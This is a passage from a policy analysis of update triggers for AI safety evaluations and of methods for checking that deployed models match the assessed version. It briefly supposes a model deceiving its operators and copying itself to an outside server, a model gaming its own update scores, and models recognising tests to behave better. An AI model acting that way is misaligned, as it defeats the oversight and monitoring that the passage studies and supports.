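The EU Code has no equivalent. A provider must report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, but this doesn't exempt the provider from any later testing. The AI Office could reasonably accept change plans for routine work, such as compressing a model to 8-bit precision, if the plan includes a fixed set of refusal and capability tests. A plan to make the model more capable would be unsuitable, because the provider can't set pass marks for abilities that nobody has predicted.

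Even a good plan covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI tool rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the rating to decide how soon to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the first tool recalibrates it under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves for elderly patients. But the second vendor calibrated its alarms to the old ratings, so the alarms may now work less well, although nobody has changed them. The first vendor's plan should at least require it to warn customers whose other systems depend on the ratings.

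A change plan also depends on the update procedure staying the same. Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises how it improves itself, earlier checks of that method may no longer apply. They cite work in which a system's answers became less correct while the scores it used to accept its own updates rose. If an AI system can edit the tests in its change plan, any edit to them should end the plan.

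### Certifying a range of updates

A change control plan requires a test after each update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe a way to guarantee one chosen property before the update takes place. They look for a region of possible weights, around the model's current ones, in which every setting meets a specification:

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in the region

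Here θ′ is a possible setting of the weights, x is an input, and y is the correct answer. The function φ is a penalty, E is its average over the kind of data in question, and δ is the highest acceptable average. In the experiments, the penalty is one minus the model's accuracy on an earlier task. With δ at 0.05, every model in the region would be at least 95% accurate on that task.

Finding the largest such region exactly is impractical, so the researchers search among simple shapes. One is a box, in which each weight has its own permitted range. They calculate a bound on the worst result anywhere in the box and make the box as large as they can while the bound still meets the specification. The developer can then train the model on any data by any method. If the new weights fall outside the box, the developer moves them to the nearest point inside.

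For a model with a single weight of 1.0, the box might run from 0.8 to 1.3. If training pushes the weight to 1.5, the developer sets it to 1.3. If the next update would add another 0.1, the weight stays at 1.3, so small steps can't add up to a large change. When the model has several earlier tasks to preserve, the developer keeps the weights where the tasks' regions overlap.

This is consistent with the theorem by Bakman and colleagues that no black-box test can guarantee a model's behaviour after an update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the model's weights and restrict the values an update may give them, while a black-box tester can do neither.

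However, the guarantee covers only the specified property, so a model could keep its accuracy on an old refusal test while learning a dangerous new skill. The guarantee also holds only with high probability, because it is based on a limited sample of data, and it may not hold if users' requests differ from that sample. It would not cover a new tool or a new standing instruction unless the specification already included it.

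In experiments on handwritten digits, small photographs, hate-speech classification and adapting a model to further languages, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues matched or beat methods that offer no guarantee. But software can easily score these tasks, whereas it is harder to score whether a model helps someone plan an attack. Bounds of this kind also tend to loosen as networks get larger and deeper, so the certified box for a frontier model might be too small for the model to learn anything useful. For now the method could support an exemption for a small classifier, such as a content filter, but not for a leading chatbot.

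### Calendar dates

A date is the crudest trigger, but it works even if nobody notices a change. Under the Code, for example, providers report on their most capable models every six months. A provider can skip a report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last one, or if the provider will release a more capable model within a month.

The duty to update a report every six months applies only to a provider's most capable models. A model may lose that status when the provider releases a stronger one, even if millions of people still use it. If it does, only a change or an outside event will prompt a new report. A better rule would keep the six-monthly update for any widely used model that the provider is still modifying.

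The AI Act's certificates last much longer. Under Article 44, a certificate for a high-risk system is valid for up to five years if the system falls under EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and up to four years if it is for one of the sensitive uses in Annex III. The certifying body can renew it after a reassessment.

Few Annex III systems need a certificate, so among them the four-year limit mainly affects biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Article 43 lets providers of tools for hiring, education and credit scoring carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body issues a certificate. These assessments have no expiry date, and only a substantial modification requires a new one.

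New York City sets a much shorter period for hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the previous year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

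Suppose an audit in January finds that a tool selects 40% of women and 42% of men, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.95. In February the vendor replaces the underlying model, and the rates become 30% and 45%. The ratio has fallen to 0.67, but the audit remains valid until the following January because the law's time limit does not depend on changes to the tool. A time limit is a useful backstop for changes that nobody reports, but deliberate changes by the vendor need their own rule.

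### Events outside the model

An evaluation can also become unreliable even if the model doesn't change. Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses involving the model "or a similar model" as grounds for an update. A similar model, which may belong to another company, is one that the provider assumes, from the information it has, to be materially similar in capabilities, tendencies and access to tools. If a rival's model deceives its operators and copies itself to an outside server, the provider of a comparable model has to ask whether its own tests would have revealed the same tendency.

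The provider first has to hear about the incident. The Code requires providers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Companies must report their own incidents to the authorities within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, but don't have to tell their competitors. The AI Office may therefore be the only body that knows both about an incident and which other models resemble the one involved. It should send the providers of those models at least a short description of the incident.

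Better evaluation methods can also undermine an earlier result. The Code requires an update if new developments materially improve the state of the art or suggest that the old assessment was materially inaccurate. For instance, UK AISI's long runs with GPT-6 Astra would give a laboratory that had always stopped its hacking tests after a day reason to doubt many of its earlier passing results.

The effect on an exemption is easy to calculate. If a model has a prior chance p of being unsafe and passes a test that detects a fault with probability d, the remaining chance is

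p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a model has a 1.5% prior chance of a fault and passes a test believed to catch 60% of faults, the remaining chance is about 0.61%. This is below the 0.83% break-even point in the earlier invented example, so the developer can reasonably exempt the model from another full evaluation. If researchers then discover that the test catches only 20% of faults, the remaining chance is about 1.2%, and a new evaluation with a better method is worthwhile.

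Researchers often publish new tests, and a developer can't reopen every old assessment whenever one appears. As a sensible compromise, the developer can first run the new test on the most recent fully evaluated model. If that model's result hardly changes, the exemptions that depend on it can stand, but if the result gets much worse, they should lapse together.

The loss of a safe reference model has a similar effect on every model that relied on it.

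### Systems already on the market

New laws often exempt products that are already on sale. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

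A system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The amendments clarify that this status belongs to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment. The only fixed deadline is for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

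A privately used hiring tool could keep its exemption indefinitely, but the grace period for older general-purpose models ends even if the models are never changed. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended articles, shows that their deadline is still 2 August 2027.

The open-ended exemption gives vendors a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then leave them unchanged. A vendor that discovers its tool is unfair to older applicants might put off a redesign, since a significant change would make the whole Act apply to that tool. The Act's original recitals say that a "significant change" means essentially the same as a substantial modification, but this doesn't solve the problem, because an older system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act in which its provider could have planned changes.

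Some protection is arguably fair, because a small company that sold a lawful product should not have to withdraw it immediately, and buyers may depend on it. But a fixed end date, like the one for public authorities, would provide that protection without rewarding companies for leaving an untested design unchanged. Until one is set, the Commission could at least state that a change which only corrects a safety or fairness fault does not end the exemption.

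### Many small updates

Triggers that depend on the size of a change need a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter more than the threshold. Suppose each release has g times the effective compute of the one before, and a developer must run a full evaluation when effective compute has risen by a factor of m. If the developer measures from the last fully evaluated model, the trigger fires at the first release n for which

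gⁿ ≥ m, or n ≥ ln m / ln g

With g = 1.5 and m = 4, the right-hand side is about 3.4, so the trigger fires at the fourth release:

| Release | Compared with the last fully evaluated model | Compared with the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Second | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |
| Third | 3.38 times | 1.5 times |
| Fourth | 5.06 times, so a full evaluation is due | 1.5 times |

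If the developer measures from the previous release, the trigger never fires. After eight releases the model would have almost 26 times the original's effective compute, and nobody would have had to evaluate it fully.

Medical statisticians call this problem "biocreep". Each new drug in a series may be only slightly worse than the last, yet the final one may be barely better than no treatment. A non-inferiority test with a margin of one percentage point has the same weakness if the developer compares each variant only with its immediate predecessor. Five successive passes could raise the rate of harmful responses from 2% to nearly 7%.

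The rules differ in the baseline they use, and some leave it unclear:

| Rule | Baseline | Do small changes add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy of May 2025, with the fourfold trigger | The last model to have a full evaluation | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy since May 2026 | Any model whose risks the company has publicly analysed | Often not |
| EU Code, material changes | The case for accepting the risks in the current report | Probably |
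| EU Code, six-monthly reports | The last report or update | Yes, since any change in capabilities, tendencies or tool access removes the "no change" exception |
| EU Code, similarly safe models | The safe reference model | Yes, unless a similarly safe model can become a reference itself |
| AI Act, substantial modification | The conformity assessment | Probably |
| AI Act, older high-risk systems | The design when the rules start to apply | Unclear |
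| AI Act, companies that modify another developer's model | The original model's training compute | Unclear for successive changes |

The EU Code does not quite settle whether small changes should be added together, because Measure 7.6 refers to capabilities that "have changed or will change materially" without saying since when. But that is only an example of the general condition that something has undermined the provider's case for accepting the risks. The provider made that case for the model as it stood in the current report, so it should add up every change since then. The Code also requires the provider's safety margin to allow for capability gains after the assessment, and a fourth small gain may use up a margin that easily covered the first.

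A provider could still weaken this baseline by filing frequent updates. Each update must draw on a full assessment, but the provider may reuse the parts it considers still appropriate. If it reuses nearly everything each time, each new report will rely on increasingly old evidence.

US medical device rules deal with this more directly. In 2017 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration told manufacturers to compare each changed device with the version the agency most recently cleared, not with a later version they had changed without a new application. Congress added a similar protection for change control plans. To show that a new device is equivalent to an existing one, a company must compare it with the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan.

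Comparison with the previous release is still useful because it shows most clearly what the latest update changed, and both models are usually available to test in the same set-up. A developer should therefore run both comparisons, but the decision to continue the exemption should be based only on the comparison with the last fully evaluated model. The developer therefore needs to keep that older model in working order after customers have stopped using it.

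### One model over a year

Imagine a company that offers a systemic-risk model called Alder in the EU and follows the Code. The company also has its own policy of repeating the full evaluation for each risk once Alder's effective compute reaches four times that of the version last fully tested for that risk. Updates below that threshold get only a light evaluation.

| Month | Event | Effective compute, January = 1 | Effect on the exemption |
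|---|---|---|---|
| January | Full evaluation and report | 1 | Begins for later versions |
| February | New instructions that make Alder more concise | 1 | Continues |
| March | Further training | 1.5 | Continues |
| April | Alder can send email for its users | 1.5 | Ends for every risk except weapons |
| June | Further training | 2.25 | Continues |
| August | Further training | 3.38 | Continues, with less margin |
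| October | Six-monthly report due | 3.38 | Ends, except for results that are still appropriate |
| November | Serious incident involving a rival's model | 3.38 | Ends for manipulation and cyberattacks |
| December | Further training | 5.06 | Depends on what the company tested in October |

The February and March updates pass the light evaluation, and the company reasonably concludes that its January case still holds. April's update leaves the weights unchanged, but it lets Alder contact strangers without a person copying out the message. That creates new ways to manipulate people, send fraudulent emails and act without supervision. The company must assess those risks again before it offers the feature in the EU. It keeps the January results for weapons, because the ability to send email hardly affects whether Alder can design one.

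The April report also restarts the six-month clock, so the next report is due in October rather than July. By August, effective compute has more than tripled, and the company needs good test results to maintain that the increase has made no material difference to weapons risks. If the company compared the August update only with the June version, it would look as minor as the one in March.

In November, a rival's model of similar ability, which can also send email, tricks bank staff into revealing their passwords. Alder has not changed since October, but the company now has reason to doubt its tests for manipulation and cyberattacks. Because the company did not trigger the update by changing the model, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to revise its report, and Alder can stay on the market if its risks remain acceptable.

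December's release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the October version. If the company fully retested weapons risks in October, that increase is below the fourfold trigger. If it reused the January results, the baseline for weapons is still the January version. December's release has 5.06 times that version's effective compute, so the exemption has expired. The October report would carry the same date either way, so a report should state, for each risk, which version the company last tested in full and when.

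## Checking that the deployed model is the one assessed

Recording which version a company tested helps only if someone can tell whether customers are still using that version. This is easy to check with a downloaded model, because anyone can compare the files. Users of an online service see only the model's name and its replies, and the provider can change the model without changing the name.

### How the model behind a name changes

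Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, list the parts that providers update without changing the model's name: the weights, standing instructions, document search, filters, settings, hardware and serving software. A provider can also compress the model or route some requests to a different one. Most of these changes are ordinary maintenance.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because it had become less responsive to requests to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these were openly different versions. The study therefore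 shows how much an update can change a model, but not that OpenAI hid one.

Users had less warning in several later cases. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The model's name didn't change, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't know whether their results still applied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes two more cases from 2025. xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions three times, which the company blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

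The risk is greater when another company resells access. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers, each offering eight well-known models. They used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 services appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of correctly labelled services, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 11. But some of the matches may be wrong, because at least two of the apparent substitutes were larger than the advertised model, and switching to a larger model is unlikely to save money.

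Even when fingerprinting correctly matches a deployed model to the one assessed, the two may behave differently. Google's service for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions, while versions from three resellers averaged 37%, although fingerprinting identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. On one jailbreak test, the resellers' versions also gave less harmful answers than Google's, so running that test through a reseller would have made Google's version look safer than it is.

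### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this check as a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference and to the service, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. The reference might be a downloaded copy of the weights or the same service at an earlier date.

The test needs a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token. If x and x′ are answers from the reference and y and y′ are answers from the service, the distance between the two sources is

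MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and E is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The distance is large if answers resemble others from their own source more than they resemble answers from the other source.

Suppose the reference answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and "no" otherwise, and the service gives each answer half the time. Two reference answers match 68% of the time, two service answers match 50% of the time, and a reference answer matches a service answer 50% of the time. The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the service also said "yes" 80% of the time, the distance would be zero.

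Even two samples of answers from the same model differ a little by chance. To see whether chance could explain the distance, the tester can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two new groups, recalculate the distance and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones, the tester concludes that the models differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

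In simulations, Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. Its median power was 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a compressed or watermarked model about three times in four. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as AI-written.) The test could also detect fine-tuning on unrelated computer code.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one of four Llama models. Eleven (35%) differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the test allowed either of two common levels of precision. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

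A large distance doesn't show that a service is unsafe. Distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much services differed on a coding test. The method is also less reliable at detecting slight compression and at telling apart models from the same family. For example, it distinguished the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A regulator that ran the test weekly at the 5% level would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm a year, even if the service never changed. A single alarm should therefore lead to a second test, not the immediate loss of an exemption.

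### When only some requests go elsewhere

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found larger weaknesses in Model Equality Testing. It did no better than chance when a service sent 20% of requests to an 8-bit version of a large model. For smaller models, its power was below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. Gao and colleagues found a higher median power, probably in part because their tests included heavier compression and watermarks.

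Simpler checks did worse. Classifiers trained to tell the original models' text from the compressed models' text were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name reveals little about its size or whether it has been compressed, and a provider can instruct the model to give a false name.

Several methods from 2026 address partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, first adjusts for changes that affect every answer, such as a different temperature (the setting for how randomly a model chooses words). It then counts the individual answers that still look implausible for the advertised model. The company reports that this method detects low rates of substitution using few requests.

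*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of complete substitutions but only 8% of small temperature changes to the same model. It also flagged 61% of changes in reasoning effort. A customer checking for fraud might consider these last flags false alarms, but a safety regulator may want to know about such changes, since a model's abilities can depend on how long it reasons.

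A provider that recognises the test can defeat all these methods by sending the tester's questions to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary-looking questions and several accounts, but Ristea and Mavroudis argue that no set of questions can catch a provider that has prepared for it.

### Cheap alarms for any change

Some services return the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token, and compare the average log probabilities from two periods. In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

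Researchers tracked 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change or explained one. The method requires some cooperation from providers, because it needs endpoints that return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI services, did so.

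Chauvin and colleagues' 2026 method detects changes to a model using only its text output. At the lowest temperature, a model usually gives the same first word every time. But for some inputs, two words are almost equally likely, and tiny variations in the computation make the model alternate between them. A slight change to the weights can make one word clearly more likely. The tester finds a few such inputs and sends them repeatedly, checking whether one of the words disappears or a new one appears. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

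Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. One change matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. Software that used the old name would have started receiving the new model's answers, even if its operators had not seen the notice.

These alarms detect that something changed but not whether the change matters. They would probably also miss a new filter that acts only on questions about weapons, because it would not change the answer to "x".

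Providers' own labels are a poor substitute. OpenAI attached a "system fingerprint" to some answers, identifying the set-up that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints for six model names over two months in 2026. The most stable, a dated version of GPT-4o, still returned 37 different fingerprints. Many of these probably reflect changes in servers or software rather than behaviour, since Chauvin and colleagues had detected no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints in 2025. A regulator can't use a label that changes this often to decide when to repeat a safety test.

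### Watching one behaviour

A regulator may care less about whether a model has changed than about whether it has become more dangerous. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, test one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. An automated judge scores answers from the old and new versions between 0 and 1, and the test places imaginary bets that the scores differ. It starts with $1 and updates its wealth W after each prompt:

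new W = old W × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

Here b and b′ are the two versions' scores, and φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier answers how to bet. The tolerance ε is the largest shift the tester will accept. If the behaviour has shifted by no more than ε, the chance of wealth ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so the tester can check continuously without accumulating false alarms. If each prompt multiplied the wealth by 1.01, the test would raise the alarm after about 300 prompts.

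When the researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B by fine-tuning, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 answers. It can miss a fault that appears only after a rare trigger, and it needs a reliable way to score the behaviour, which doesn't yet exist for deception. Finding no change with this test is also weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test, because this test starts by assuming that nothing important has changed.

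### Whether one model descends from another

Lineage tests can check a company's claim that its model is a fine-tune of one already assessed. They can also find the descendants of a model with a newly discovered fault. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give both models random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token:

similarity = matching answers / number of prompts

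The test compares the suspected descendant's outputs with those of its supposed parent and several unrelated models. If it agrees with the supposed parent 60% of the time and with no unrelated model more than 40%, it is probably a descendant, provided there are enough prompts to rule out chance. Across more than 600 models, 90–95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80–90% of true descendants. The largest models had only 4 billion weights, and nobody was trying to hide their origin.

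Tests with more access can do better. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares models' weights and correctly identified every related pair among 21 open-weight models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) can work from a suspect model's text but requires the original developer's training data. *Stemma* (2026) requires the original model's output scores and assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test.

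A positive result establishes ancestry, not safety, so a regulator should use it to decide which models to test.

### Hashes and secure hardware

A cryptographic hash turns a file into a short code that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the weights it tested, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can check that their copy is identical. Users of an online service can't do this because they don't have access to the file.

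Secure hardware can check it for them. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that keeps even the computer's operator from reading or altering what runs inside. It can sign a report, called an attestation, that lists the hashes of the loaded software and weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an evaluation to later answers:

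1. The developer loads encrypted weights into the secure environment, and the auditor loads the encrypted test code and questions. Neither has to show its material to the other.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a record containing the result and the hashes of the model, code and questions. A public log stores the record.
3. When a user later sends a request, the hardware checks that the loaded model matches the record and signs the answer.

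A signed record proves which weights the auditor tested, that the stated test ran, and that the same weights produced a particular answer, as long as the hardware is sound. It doesn't prove that the test was adequate. A model could pass a weak set of questions, or recognise the test and behave better than usual, and the signature would still be valid. The record must also cover filters, tools and instructions, or the provider could change them freely.

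For their prototype, Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits to fit it into the secure environment. The hardware can certify that the compressed version came from the original, but not that the two are equally safe.

Costs depend heavily on the hardware. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as an unprotected graphics chip (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model on one secure GPU, it processed only 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% fewer with one. Leading models need many GPUs, which the technology did not yet support in 2025, according to Schnabl and colleagues.

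Users also have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack secure hardware. A mathematical proof of the computation would remove the need for that trust, but Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce one for a model with 13 billion weights.

### What a regulator could use now

| Method | Cooperation needed | Reported cost | Main gap |
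|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | None, if the tester has a reference | Under $1 per audit | Partial substitution and slight compression |
| Probability tracking | Provider must return probabilities | $0.14 a year for hourly checks | Doesn't show what changed |
| Tracking near-tied words | None | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | Doesn't show what changed |
| Behaviour-shift test | None, if the tester has saved or can still obtain the old version's answers | Hundreds to thousands of answers | Rare triggers and behaviour that is hard to score |
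| Lineage test from text | None | A modest number of prompts | Deliberate disguise, and no evidence of safety |
| Attested evaluation | Full cooperation and special hardware | From 3% lower throughput to 48 times the price | Quality of the test |

The statistical methods can already serve as alarms, but they are too uncertain to justify a penalty on their own. An evaluator should save a sample of answers from the exact system it tests and compare them with the public version's answers on release day. This could reveal a mismatch like the one with Mythos 5.2, where METR had received a stronger version than Anthropic shipped. Inexpensive tracking could then continue until the exemption ends. If an alarm persists, the regulator should ask the provider what changed and repeat the light evaluation.

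Providers can block even a check that needs only one token of output. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible. A regulator could require providers to accept one-token requests and return token probabilities.

A regulator could also require every vendor declaration to include hashes of the weights, instructions and filters. An inspector could later compare them with the files on the company's servers, and a mismatch would be much easier to penalise than a disputed change in behaviour. Full attestation is harder to demand for the largest models, but a content filter small enough to run on one secure GPU would be a practical place to start.
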